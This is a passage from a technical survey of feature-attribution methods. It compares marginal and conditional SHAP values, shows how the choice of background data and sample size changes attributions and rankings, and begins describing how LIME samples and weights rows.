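Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither value function is right in general. In their view, marginal values suit users who want to know how a particular model behaves, while conditional values suit users who want to use the model to find relationships in the data.

They derive both attributions for linear models. The marginal attribution is w_j (x_j − mean of x_j), whether or not the features are correlated. The conditional attribution requires the average of the missing features for every set S, which they calculate by assuming the features are Gaussian. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, but the slow part of the calculation doesn't depend on the row, so their algorithm does it once and then explains each row with a few matrix multiplications.

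In a simulation, Chen and colleagues explain the model x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3 at the input (1, 1, 1). With independent features, both kinds of SHAP give 1, 2 and 3. If features 2 and 3 have correlation ρ, their exact conditional attributions become 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, which are 2.4 and 2.6 when ρ = 0.8. Correlation therefore brings the conditional attributions of these features closer together. Chen and colleagues also found that the estimates needed more samples to converge as the correlation rose.

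Their example of an unused feature is body mass index in a US health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Marginal SHAP gives body mass index no importance, while conditional SHAP gives it some and gives the other four features less. Chen and colleagues suggest this could help detect bias, because a model may still rely on a sensitive attribute through correlated features after developers remove it. They add that an ordinary correlation analysis could also find these correlated features.

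Two further experiments match the two purposes. For the first, explaining a model, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result was almost inevitable, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model removes exactly its marginal attribution from the output, so no other ranking can do better on this test. The test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature while the rest stay the same.

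Chen and colleagues compared marginal and conditional SHAP as ways to learn about the data, using measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. Then they trained a Lasso model, a linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero. Among correlated genes, a Lasso tends to keep a few and drop the rest, including some that matter. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP, though both did better than chance.

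Changing the model worked about as well as changing the value function. Using marginal SHAP for both, Elastic Net, a regression similar to the Lasso that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, recovered more of the true genes than the Lasso did. Fitting it took seconds, whereas estimating the conditional values for the Lasso took six hours on a laptop. A researcher who only wants a list of candidate genes therefore has a strong reason to choose a different model and keep marginal SHAP.

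### The case for marginal values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue more firmly that marginal values are the right ones and that conditional values come from confusing observing with intervening. If we observe that someone has a large waist, we also learn something about their body mass index, but typing a larger waist measurement into a model's input form doesn't change the entry for body mass index.

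They separate the real features of a person from the numbers that go into the algorithm. The real features may cause one another in ways nobody fully understands, but the numbers in the input are causes of the output and of nothing else. To measure the effect of some inputs, we fix those inputs and let the others vary as they usually do. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, this gives

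E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ],

where Y is the model's output and "do" marks an intervention. The right-hand side is the marginal value function. The missing features still come together from one row, so their correlations with one another survive, and only their link to the known features disappears.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg and Lee's marginal approximation was correct and the conditional definition behind it was wrong. They therefore warn against attempts to "improve" KernelSHAP by accounting for correlations between features, and cite the work of Aas and colleagues as an example.

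Sundararajan and Najmi make a similar criticism using the axioms behind Shapley values. One axiom, Dummy, requires that a feature with no effect get no credit. The axiom holds for the value function v, but users care about the model f. Conditional averaging can give a feature an effect in v that it doesn't have in f, as with feature 2 in model A.

Conditional attributions can also show an effect in the wrong direction. Sundararajan and Najmi use the model 100x + y with three equally common rows, (x, y) = (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y always raises the prediction, yet the conditional attribution of y is about +16 for the row (1, 0) and about −8 for the row (1, 1). A reader who compared the two rows would conclude that y lowers the output. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so it reliably indicates a high prediction.

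Some of their criticism concerns a version of conditional SHAP that estimates v(S) from the training rows that match the known values exactly. With continuous features, the explained row may be the only match. Knowing any single feature then identifies the row, so whichever feature comes first in an order gets all the credit, and averaging over orders gives every feature the same attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi tested this with a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of the ten available features. Conditional SHAP also assigned credit to the other seven, and after they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features received identical attributions. Better estimators avoid this extreme result, so it is a weaker objection than the failure of the Dummy axiom, which remains even when the conditional distribution is known exactly.

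Defenders of conditional values answer that users may want an unused feature to receive credit. In the leukaemia example, a gene that the Lasso dropped may still be worth testing, and Chen and colleagues conclude that Dummy is not always a useful axiom. Similarly, if a lender removes ethnicity from a model but keeps the postcode, the model's predictions may still carry much of the same information.

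### The case for conditional values

Aas and colleagues start from the definition in the SHAP paper and treat KernelSHAP's assumption that features are independent as a flaw that can make its explanations very wrong when features are dependent. In one of their experiments, with three Gaussian features and a linear model, KernelSHAP was less accurate than every alternative they tried once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05.

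Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, partly with Gaussian features, and found marginal SHAP more accurate. The two groups reached different results because they measured error against different values. Aas and colleagues used the exact conditional values, while Janzing and colleagues used w_j (x_j − mean of x_j), which is the exact marginal value. The experiments show that each method estimates its own target well, but they can't settle which target to choose.

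Frye and colleagues offer a test that depends less on the definition. They generated data with 20 features. In a normal row, all 20 are close to 0 or all 20 are close to 1. In an outlier, the first five are close to the opposite value from the other 15. An isolation forest, a tree-based method for detecting unusual rows, found the outliers with 100% accuracy. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if the first five features received the five largest attributions. About a quarter of the marginal explanations failed when the data had very little noise, and about two thirds failed at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations failed far less often.

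Marginal SHAP does badly here because it mixes values from different rows. Combining a row of zeros with a row of ones produces a mixture that the forest classifies as an outlier, so the explanation compares a real outlier with many artificial ones. Supporters of marginal values could object that the "correct" answer describes how the data arose rather than how this forest computes its score, but a user who wanted to know why a transaction looked suspicious would probably agree with Frye and colleagues.

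They also show that a marginal attribution of zero need not mean that a model has stopped depending on an attribute in practice. Using census data, they trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions gave the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The marginal importance of sex fell to zero, while conditional SHAP explained both versions similarly. An auditor who relied on the marginal value would have recorded a large change, although the decisions had hardly changed. Sundararajan and Najmi raise the opposite risk with conditional values, which is that an auditor may conclude that a model uses a sensitive feature when it uses only a legitimate one correlated with it.

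Frye and colleagues also connect conditional values to the data itself. If a classifier's probabilities are exactly right, its conditional value function is P(y | x_S), the true probability of the outcome given the known features, which does not depend on the model. They tested a practical version of this on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest to predict whether a person had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs, then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those answers. The first forest's conditional global importances agreed with the average gain in accuracy from adding each answer to the retrained forests. Real models are never exactly right, so claim 3 holds for conditional values only to the extent that the models' predictions agree on realistic inputs.

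### Inputs that never occur

Another drawback of marginal SHAP, besides ignoring correlations between features, is that its result depends on how the model behaves on unlikely inputs. Training puts little or no constraint on that behaviour. In the Gaussian example, when x_1 is 1, 95% of real values of x_2 lie between about 0.05 and 1.75. Marginal SHAP draws x_2 without regard to x_1, so more than half of its draws fall outside that range.

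Models that agree on real data can make very different predictions for inputs unlike that data. A linear model continues its slope indefinitely, while a tree returns the value of whichever leaf the input reaches. Suppose a town has four equally common kinds of flat. Small flats measure 25 square metres and rent for 360 euros with one room or 420 with two. Large flats measure 120 square metres and rent for 1,300 euros with four rooms or 1,360 with five. The linear model 100 + 8 × size + 60 × rooms predicts all four rents exactly. So does a tree that splits first on size, then separates one room from two among small flats and four from five among large ones.

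To explain the rent of the smallest flat, marginal SHAP also needs predictions for combinations such as 25 square metres with five rooms. The linear model predicts 600 euros for that input. The tree puts it in the same leaf as the small two-room flat and predicts 420. For a flat of 120 square metres with one room, the linear model predicts 1,120 and the tree 1,300. The average rent is 860, so the attributions must add up to −500:

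| Model and value function | Size | Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| linear model, marginal | −380 | −120 |
| tree, marginal | −462.50 | −37.50 |
| either model, conditional | −235 | −265 |

Under marginal SHAP, the number of rooms matters about three times as much in the linear model as in the tree, even though both models make the same prediction for every flat in the town. Conditional SHAP gives both models the same explanation. It also ranks rooms above size, because knowing that the flat has one room identifies it completely, while knowing that it has 25 square metres leaves two possibilities.

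*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a feature computed from two others, such as x_3 = x_1 · x_2, which analysts often add to their data. When marginal SHAP fixes x_1 and x_2 and draws x_3 from another row, x_3 almost certainly no longer equals x_1 · x_2, and the model was not trained on any such input. This reliance on unrealistic inputs also makes marginal explanations easy to manipulate, because someone can change how a model behaves on those inputs while leaving its decisions on real cases almost unchanged.

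Liu and colleagues, who side with Janzing and colleagues, reply that the objection depends on the purpose. Someone studying the trained model itself may care how it behaves outside the training data. A developer might want to know that the linear model would predict 600 euros for a tiny flat with five rooms. But Liu and colleagues concede that someone using the model to learn about the true relationship between inputs and outcome can't determine the marginal values of that relationship from the data, unless the features are independent or the analyst adds assumptions about its form. In the town with four kinds of flat, nobody can know what a 25-square-metre flat with five rooms would cost.

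### Which features take part

Kumar and colleagues find serious faults in both value functions and call the choice between them a catch-22. They object that marginal values rely on unrealistic inputs. With conditional values, they argue, features the model doesn't use can receive credit, so someone has to decide which features to include in the calculation, and that decision affects the attributions of all the others.

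Suppose a model outputs 1 if features A and B are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The features are independent, and each equals 1 half the time. At (1, 1), v is 0.25 with nothing known, 0.5 with either feature known and 1 with both, so each feature gets 0.375. If we add a feature C that is an exact copy of B, the model and its predictions stay the same, but conditional SHAP now gives A about 0.417, and B and C about 0.167 each. A's attribution is now two and a half times B's, and B and C together get about 0.333, less than B got alone. Marginal SHAP is unaffected as long as the model ignores C.

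The same choice causes another failure that Sundararajan and Najmi report. The conditional attributions for a sum of two functions can differ from the sum of the attributions for each function, which would be a problem for tree ensembles. In their example, one function uses only y and the other only x, and they explain each function with its own feature alone but the sum with both. If all three calculations include both x and y, the attributions do add up. An analyst can therefore avoid this problem by fixing the list of features in advance, but still has to justify the list.

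Kumar and colleagues also dispute the label "model-agnostic" for a reason that applies to both value functions. For an additive model with independent features, SHAP values match the common intuition that larger coefficients matter more. For a product of independent features with mean zero, every feature gets an equal share of the prediction, whatever its value. If two features have values 1 and 10, each gets 5. SHAP runs on both models, but Kumar and colleagues argue that its values are much less informative for the product. This point is narrower than claims 2 and 3 because it concerns how useful the SHAP values are, not whether they stay the same.

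### Estimating conditional values

Marginal values need only the model and some background rows. Conditional values also need the distribution of the missing features given each set of known ones, which must be estimated. Aas and colleagues tried several methods. One assumes that all features follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Another keeps each feature's observed distribution and uses a Gaussian copula to describe how the features depend on one another. A third assumes no particular distribution shape and averages over training rows, giving more weight to rows whose known features are close to those of the explained row. Their combined approach uses the third method when up to three features are known and one of the Gaussian methods when more are known, because close matches become scarce.

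The weighted average has a bandwidth σ, which controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. As σ grows, all rows end up with equal weight and the result becomes that of KernelSHAP. A single setting can therefore move an explanation all the way from conditional to marginal SHAP. For model A in the Gaussian example, the only entry that changes is the one for feature 2 alone. With plenty of data, its estimate is 1.8 / (1 + σ²), and the attributions at (1, 1) are:

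| Rows that count towards the average | Feature 1 | Feature 2 (unused) |
|---|---|---|
| only the explained row itself | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| nearby rows, σ = 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| nearby rows, σ = 0.5 | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| nearby rows, σ = 1 | 1.55 | 0.45 |
| all rows equally | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The exact conditional values are 1.1 and 0.9, so a small bandwidth works well here. With few rows, however, a small bandwidth leaves only a handful of neighbours, which makes the estimates noisy. Aas and colleagues tried a fixed bandwidth of 0.1 and a statistical criterion that picks the bandwidth from the data. The criterion did better in their experiment with three Gaussian features.

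Recent work has improved the estimates without removing the choice. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) sorts the existing methods into two families. Monte Carlo methods draw the missing features from an estimated distribution and average the model's outputs. Regression methods instead train a second model to predict the output f(x) from the known features alone, which works because the prediction that minimizes squared error is the conditional average. The most accurate version trains a separate regression for every set of features, which means about a thousand regressions for ten features.

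Olsen and Christensen reduce this work with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. It takes a new dataset as input and makes predictions without further training. TabPFN gave the most accurate conditional SHAP values in most of their tests, and in the rest it came close to the best method in a fraction of the time.

In a simulation with eight Gaussian features, the methods that assumed a Gaussian or similar distribution estimated conditional values most accurately. When Olsen and Christensen drew the features from the skewed Burr distribution instead, those methods became notably less accurate. The best method also depended on the model being explained. TabPFN did best when that model was smooth, while tree-based regressions were slightly more accurate for models with jumps. An analyst who uses one estimator to explain both a neural network and boosted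 trees may therefore get more accurate conditional values for one of them, and part of the difference between the two explanations could come from the estimator.

Statisticians are still working out how to quantify the uncertainty in such estimates. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops an estimator for continuous features that also builds on copulas. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, trace the difficulties of approximating SHAP largely to the choices of how many feature sets to evaluate and which distribution to use for the missing features. Users of the SHAP library make both choices, even if only by accepting the defaults.

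## How the background data changes SHAP values

Both marginal and conditional SHAP require a choice of which rows supply the missing values, and that choice alone can reverse the sign of every attribution.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants as 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt, with both amounts in thousands of euros, and approves scores of 2 or more. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 20 has a score of 5 − 4 = 1, so the bank rejects the application. The average applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 25. With all applicants as the background data, marginal SHAP gives

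income: 0.1 × (50 − 40) = +1,
debt: −0.2 × (20 − 25) = +1.

Approved applicants have an average income of 60 and an average debt of 15. With only these people as the background data, the attributions become

income: 0.1 × (50 − 60) = −1,
debt: −0.2 × (20 − 15) = −1.

The model and the applicant are the same in both calculations, and both results are correct. This person earns more and owes less than the average applicant, but earns less and owes more than the average person who got a loan. So we can't interpret a SHAP value without knowing who the applicant is being compared with. If the bank used the first background for its rejection letter, it would have no reasons to list, because both features raised the score.

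### Averaging over single rows

*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) proves that SHAP over a set of background rows is the average of the SHAP values for each row alone. Herren and colleagues derive the same result from KernelSHAP's regression. It holds for marginal SHAP because v(S) is an average over the background rows and the Shapley formula only adds and subtracts multiples of v, so averaging before or after applying the formula gives the same values.

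Suppose the background consists of two people, one with an income of 30 and a debt of 35, the other with an income of 50 and a debt of 15. Their average is again 40 and 25. Compared with the first person, our applicant gets +2 for income and +3 for debt. Compared with the second, the applicant gets 0 for income and −1 for debt. The averages are +1 and +1, as before, but the +1 for debt combines an advantage over the first person with a smaller disadvantage against the second.

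*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2020) treats SHAP values as contrastive explanations, which account for the difference between one prediction and the predictions for a chosen set of reference inputs.

Averaging the attributions over the background rows gives the same result as comparing with the average row if the model is linear, but the results can differ a lot for other models. The original DeepSHAP compared with the average row, which Chen, Lundberg and Lee corrected. Herren and colleagues examine a function that contains the term 1.5 × |x_2| and explain an input with x_2 = 1. The attribution for x_2 is 1.50 when the background is a single point at zero, but 0.31 when it is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average of x_2 is zero in both cases, but the average of |x_2| over the distribution is about 0.8.

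### Which rows to compare with

The loan applicant's attributions against four possible backgrounds are:

| Background | Average income | Average debt | Average score | Income gets | Debt gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a single point at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | +5 | −4 |
| all applicants | 40 | 25 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| approved applicants | 60 | 15 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| similar approved applicants | 51 | 15 | 2.1 | −0.1 | −1 |

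A single reference point is the easiest background to understand. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that adds up four features, explained at the input (1, 2, 3, 4). Against a row of zeros, the attributions are 1, 2, 3 and 4, as most people would expect of a sum. Against 100 rows drawn at random between 0 and 10, all four attributions are negative, and the first feature's is the largest in magnitude instead of the smallest. Geada and colleagues point out that they know zero is a good reference only because they know how the model works, which users of a real model usually don't.

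A badly chosen reference point can hide features that matter. Chen, Lundberg and Lee trained a neural network to classify small photographs and explained its predictions by comparing the photographs with an all-black image. Dark regions received low attributions because a dark pixel hardly differs from a black one. When they used 1,000 random images as the background instead, dark regions that seemed relevant to the classification also received credit. Herren and colleagues cite Google's advice to use a single reference point only if it is informative.

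Using a sample of the training data as the background avoids the need to pick a single point and shows how a case differs from the population as a whole, but that population may be too broad for the purpose. Chen, Lundberg and Lee also trained a neural network on a US health survey to predict whether a person would die within 15 years, and explained its prediction for a 67-year-old man. Compared with everyone in the survey, his age and sex accounted for most of his high predicted risk, but a doctor already knows that a man of 67 is at greater risk than a random adult. Compared with men over 60, his age and sex no longer mattered much, and the explanation suggested that he might have no cause for concern.

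In the second comparison, marginal SHAP must give sex an attribution of exactly zero. Every background row has the same sex as the man, so replacing his value with one from the background changes nothing. The same applies to any feature that is constant in the background and equal to the explained value. Someone who wanted to hide a model's reliance on sex could therefore explain each woman's prediction against other women only. Subtler manipulation is also possible. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a deliberately skewed background can substantially distort SHAP explanations.

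A background can also be too narrow. Herren and colleagues explain the linear function −2x_1 + 1.5x_2 + 0.5x_3 at the input (1, 1, 1). Against independent normal features with mean zero, the attributions are −2, 1.5 and 0.5. Against a narrow distribution centred on the input itself, all three are zero, because every feature then equals its average. (Their table also includes a correlated background, but for that one they switch to conditional SHAP, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rows.)

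### Counterfactual backgrounds

Someone whose loan application has failed may want to know what to change. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, argue that the background should then consist of counterfactuals, which are inputs close to the explained one that get the opposite decision. They compare four backgrounds:

- the whole training set;
- all training rows with the opposite label;
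- all training rows for which the model predicts the opposite outcome;
- the 100 training rows nearest to the explained row for which the model predicts the opposite outcome.

The first three backgrounds contain many people very different from the applicant. A young customer with a new account learns little from a comparison with home-owners who have banked there for decades. In the loan example, the approved applicants as a group have much higher incomes than the rejected applicant, so income accounts for as much of the shortfall as debt does. The similar approved applicants in the last row of the table earn almost the same as the rejected applicant but owe less, so debt accounts for nearly all of the shortfall when they are the background.

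Attributions still don't show whether to raise or lower a feature, so Albini and colleagues add an arrow for each feature, pointing from the applicant's value towards the average of the counterfactuals. They tested the combined method, Counterfactual SHAP, on boosted trees for two credit datasets and one on wine quality. For up to 4,000 rejected cases per dataset, they assumed that a person changes only the few features that contributed most to the rejection, and measured how much those features had to change to reverse the decision. On all three datasets, Counterfactual SHAP led to a smaller change more often than a larger one when compared with each of the other three backgrounds.

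Counterfactual SHAP's advantage may not come entirely from its background data. For the other three methods, Albini and colleagues gave each feature the same direction for everybody, based on its correlation with the outcome in the training data, while Counterfactual SHAP's directions were tailored to each case. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the background from the effect of the tailored directions, and it also relies on assumptions about how people respond to explanations. Regardless of the experiment, a comparison with similar people who succeeded is closer to what a rejected applicant wants to know.

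Geada and colleagues use the term "counterfactual background" differently. They choose a reference output, such as the lowest house price in the data, and generate inputs for which the model predicts roughly that output. These inputs need not resemble the one being explained. In their test on Californian house prices, this background made nearly all attributions positive, since most features raised the predicted price above the minimum. An analyst could then report how many dollars each feature adds compared with the cheapest areas.

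Backgrounds that depend on the model's predictions complicate comparisons between models. Two models that compute the same function produce the same background rows, so such a background doesn't violate claim 2. But if two accurate models give different decisions for some applicants, their "approved" rows differ, and their explanations can differ for that reason alone. Suppose a second bank uses the same scoring formula but approves scores of 1.5 or more. Its approved applicants would have a lower average score, so our applicant's attributions against them would be less negative in total. A better background for comparing models is a set of rows chosen without using either model and then used for both.

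### Drawing too few rows

Choosing a different background population changes what a SHAP value means, while drawing too few rows from the right population adds noise without changing the meaning.

A model that sums four features shows the effects of both the background population and the sample drawn from it. When each feature is drawn between 0 and 10, its average is 5, so the exact attributions at (1, 2, 3, 4) are −4, −3, −2 and −1. With their 100 random rows, Geada and colleagues obtained −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. The attributions change sign because all four values are below the new population's average, and they differ from the exact values because the 100 rows are a sample.

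Because SHAP is an average over single rows, the usual formula for the error of an average applies. If the single-row attributions of a feature have a standard deviation of s, then with K randomly drawn rows

standard error = s / √K.

Using four times as many rows therefore halves the error. Suppose incomes in the bank's data have a standard deviation of 20, debts have one of 10, and the two are uncorrelated. Multiplying these standard deviations by the sizes of the model's coefficients gives s = 2 for both features. With 100 rows the standard error is 0.2, so the estimate of an attribution whose exact value is +1 will usually fall between about 0.6 and 1.4.

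That may be accurate enough for the values, but not for their order. Suppose the applicant's income is 51 instead of 50. The exact attributions, computed against all applicants, are then +1.1 for income and +1 for debt. With 100 random rows, debt gets the larger attribution about 36% of the time. Two people who each draw their own 100 rows will get different top features about 46% of the time. With 1,600 rows each, they will still disagree about 14% of the time.

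A background of 100 rows is a common choice. The official SHAP tutorials and documentation widely use it, according to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Albini and colleagues wrote in 2022 that SHAP by default draws 100 rows at random from the background data it receives. With such a limit, a user who supplies 36,000 rows may not notice that the explanation uses only 100 of them, so it is worth checking how many rows the explainer has kept.

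People use small backgrounds to save computation. KernelSHAP has to run the model for every combination of a feature set and a background row, so 1,024 feature sets and 100 rows require 102,400 runs for one explanation. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions at this setting. They cite a study of deep-learning models by Yuan and colleagues, who found that explanations became more stable as the background grew from 100 to 1,000 rows, but required more computation.

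### How often the leading feature changes

Hwang and colleagues measured how much repeated explanations of the same model vary. They used four datasets: German Credit (988 loan applicants), Diabetes (392 patients), ACS Income (45,960 people from a US census survey) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers). On each, they trained a decision tree, a random forest, boosted trees and two neural networks, including an FT-Transformer, which adapts the architecture behind language models to tables. They explained each test prediction five times, with a new background of 100 rows each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

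For the FT-Transformer with KernelSHAP and randomly drawn rows, the results were:

| Dataset | Features | Pairs of runs with different leading features | Pairs of runs with different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 5.9% | 30% |
| ACS Income | 8 | not reported | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 42.9% | 49% |

In the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the leading feature differed across the five runs for 67.7% of borrowers. A lender that gave each borrower one main reason for a decision would often have given a different reason on another run, even though the model and the prediction were the same.

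The attributions themselves may still have changed little. Hwang and colleagues also measured the distance between the two lists of attributions in each pair, and compared it with what they would expect if the credit were spread over the features partly at random. For all datasets and models, the share of pairs that exceeded this expected distance rounded to 0%. When the largest attributions are close together, small errors are enough to reorder them, as in the example with +1.1 and +1. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this explains their results, though they did not measure the gaps for individual predictions.

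Dataset size can't explain much of the gap between Diabetes (5.9%) and Give Me Some Credit (42.9%). Diabetes has only 313 training rows, so two samples of 100 overlap more and vary less than samples from a large dataset, but this reduces the standard error by only about a sixth.

Explanations generally varied more for predictions near 50% than for confident ones, but on Give Me Some Credit the reverse was true for several types of model. In an extreme case from German Credit, the FT-Transformer gave an applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. The top three features were credit amount, existing credits and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account and credit history in another. For the median applicant in that dataset, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

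Better methods of choosing the rows helped only somewhat. One method, "compress then explain", picks 100 rows that together resemble the full dataset as closely as possible. On Give Me Some Credit, it reduced disagreement about the leading feature from 42.9% to 32.0% of pairs, but on the two small datasets disagreement rose slightly. Using more rows had a larger effect. With 1,600 random rows instead of 100, the share of pairs with different top three features on Give Me Some Credit fell from 49% to 19%.

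KernelSHAP's sampling of feature sets can also add to the variation between runs. Hwang and colleagues found that the setting meant to keep this sampling the same across runs had no effect, so they warn against attributing all the variation to the background rows. On German Credit, using all 790 training rows as the background left no random choice of rows, yet the top three features still differed in about 9% to 13% of pairs of runs for the neural networks. With 16 features there are 65,536 possible feature sets, and KernelSHAP tried at most 1,024 of them.

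This caveat probably matters little for the 42.9% figure, because Give Me Some Credit has ten features and so 1,024 feature sets, all of which fit within the limit. It matters much more for tables with many features. On a heart-disease dataset with 278 features, the leading feature differed in 34% to 38% of pairs, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the rows from that of the feature sets.

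Conditional SHAP doesn't remove the problem, because it also relies on random draws. Hwang and colleagues compared a conditional estimator using 1,000 draws with marginal KernelSHAP using 100 background rows on the Diabetes dataset. For the FT-Transformer, the top feature differed in 5.2% of pairs with the conditional method and 7.1% with the marginal one. The conditional method's lower rate may be due to its larger number of draws.

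### Stable summaries can be wrong

Users can summarise the data with k-means instead of drawing random rows. K-means groups similar rows and keeps one central point per group. Hwang and colleagues found that explanations with 100 such points varied much less between runs but were often far from those obtained with the full training data. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-background result in 89% of comparisons when the background came from k-means, and in 6% when it came from random rows.

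Replacing a group of background rows with its centre can erase unusual values. Suppose a group contains nine people with no late payments and one with ten, and a model subtracts 5 points from the score of anyone with at least five late payments. With the actual rows, the average penalty is 0.5 points, so an applicant with no late payments gets +0.5 for this feature. The group's centre is its average, one late payment, which the SHAP library rounds to zero, the nearest value in the data. The penalty then no longer applies to the background data, so the applicant's attribution is 0. Repeating the calculation gives 0 every time, so a stable result can still differ from the one the full data would give.

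Different algorithms can also treat the same summary differently. KernelSHAP weights each central point by the size of its group, but Hwang and colleagues note that Permutation SHAP, another sampling method in the library, weights all the points equally. With Permutation SHAP, a group of ten unusual borrowers has as much influence as a group of 1,000 ordinary ones.

Geada and colleagues were more positive about k-means. They explained a random forest's predictions of Californian house prices using 100 random rows, 100 k-means points and all 16,512 training rows, and found the three sets of attributions very similar. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because Geada and colleagues compared the sizes of the attributions. Hwang and colleagues also found only small differences in size, and the changes they saw were mainly in the rankings. K-means may therefore be good enough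 for estimating roughly how much each feature contributes, but it is a poor choice for deciding which three reasons to give a borrower.

### When the choice of rows hardly matters

*RelShap*, published in August 2026, presents a version of SHAP that avoids combinations of feature values ruled out by a database, such as a 35-year-old in the life stage "older". In an appendix, Lee and colleagues state that the choice of reference data has a negligible impact when the training data and the full dataset have similar distributions, which seems to contradict much of the above.

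Lee and colleagues' claim covers only the choice between using the training rows alone and using the test rows as well. If both sets come from the same population, a linear model's attributions will hardly change, because the averages hardly change. For a dataset the size of Diabetes, going from 313 training rows to all 392 rows would typically move an attribution in the loan example by about 0.05. Lee and colleagues present this as an argument rather than an experimental result, but the argument is reasonable.

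It doesn't cover the other choices, because approved applicants and men over 60 are distributed differently from the full dataset. Sampling noise also remains when the distributions are aligned, so two random samples of 100 rows from the same distribution can produce different rankings. Lee and Stoyanovich, two of the three people behind *RelShap*, also worked on the study by Hwang and colleagues that documents this noise.

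### Noise from the explainer and differences between models

Hwang and colleagues also compared how much the explanations changed when they kept the model fixed and changed the background rows, and when they kept the explainer's settings fixed and retrained the model with new random seeds. On the two small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, retraining generally changed the explanations more, with exceptions for some types of model. On the two large ones, ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit, changing the background rows had the larger effect. They don't claim that dataset size caused this pattern, and four datasets would be too few to show it.

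The comparison also depends on the number of background rows. Using 1,600 rows instead of 100 would reduce the noise in the explanations but not the effect of retraining, so on a large dataset, retraining could become the larger source of variation. A user whose explanations vary on such a dataset can therefore start by adding background rows, which is usually easier than making training more stable.

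The result also affects any test of claim 3, that accurate models trained on the same data get about the same explanation. Suppose a researcher explains two models, each with its own 100 random background rows, and finds different leading features in 40% of cases. The choice of rows alone could produce that much disagreement. On Give Me Some Credit, the FT-Transformer's leading feature changed about as often when only the rows changed. Using the same rows for both models removes some of this noise, because an unusual sample shifts the explanations of similar models in similar ways. Explaining one model again with new rows shows how much disagreement to expect from sampling alone.

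## How LIME's output depends on the model and on its sampling settings

SHAP takes its comparison rows from the background data, whereas LIME creates its own. LIME's coefficients therefore depend on how it creates and weights those rows, as well as on the model.

### What the software does with a table

With the default settings in LIME's documentation, explaining one prediction from a table of numeric columns takes six steps:

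1. LIME cuts each column into four bins at the quartiles of a training table that the user supplies. If a quarter of all flats are larger than 75 square metres, a flat of 80 falls into the bin "above 75".
2. It creates 5,000 new rows. For each column separately, it picks a bin at random and draws a value inside it from a truncated normal distribution, based on the mean and spread of the training values in that bin.
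3. It runs the model on the new rows.
4. It recodes each value as 1 if it lies in the same bin as the explained value, and as 0 otherwise. Each row gets the weight exp(−k / 2ν²), where k is its number of zeros and ν is the kernel width.
5. It selects at most ten features. If the user asks for six or fewer, it adds them to the regression one at a time. Otherwise it fits all the features and keeps those with the largest coefficients.
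6. It fits a ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, to the selected features. The resulting coefficients are the explanation.

| Step | From the model | From the training table | From the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| binning | nothing | bin edges | number and type of bins |
| sampling | nothing | mean and spread in each bin | number of rows, random seed |
| prediction | outputs for the new rows | nothing | which output to explain |
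| weighting | nothing | bin edges | kernel width |
| feature selection | the same outputs | nothing | number of features, selection method |
| ridge regression | the same outputs | nothing | strength of the penalty |

The model affects the result only through its outputs, so claim 2 holds for LIME. The new rows LIME generates don't depend on the model, so a user who fixes the seed can run several models on exactly the same rows.

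LIME draws each feature's values separately, which removes all correlation between features, even the correlation among missing features that marginal SHAP preserves. It can therefore produce inputs such as the flat of 25 square metres with five rooms, for which the linear model and the tree predicted different rents.

The default kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. With this width, a new row that falls in a different bin from the explained row in every column has a weight of exp(−1/1.125) = 0.41, however many columns there are, compared with 1 for a row in all the same bins. With ten columns, only about one new row in a million matches the explained row's bin in every column. The regression is therefore fitted almost entirely to rows from other parts of the table, so a default explanation is much less local than LIME's name suggests.

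### What the coefficients converge to

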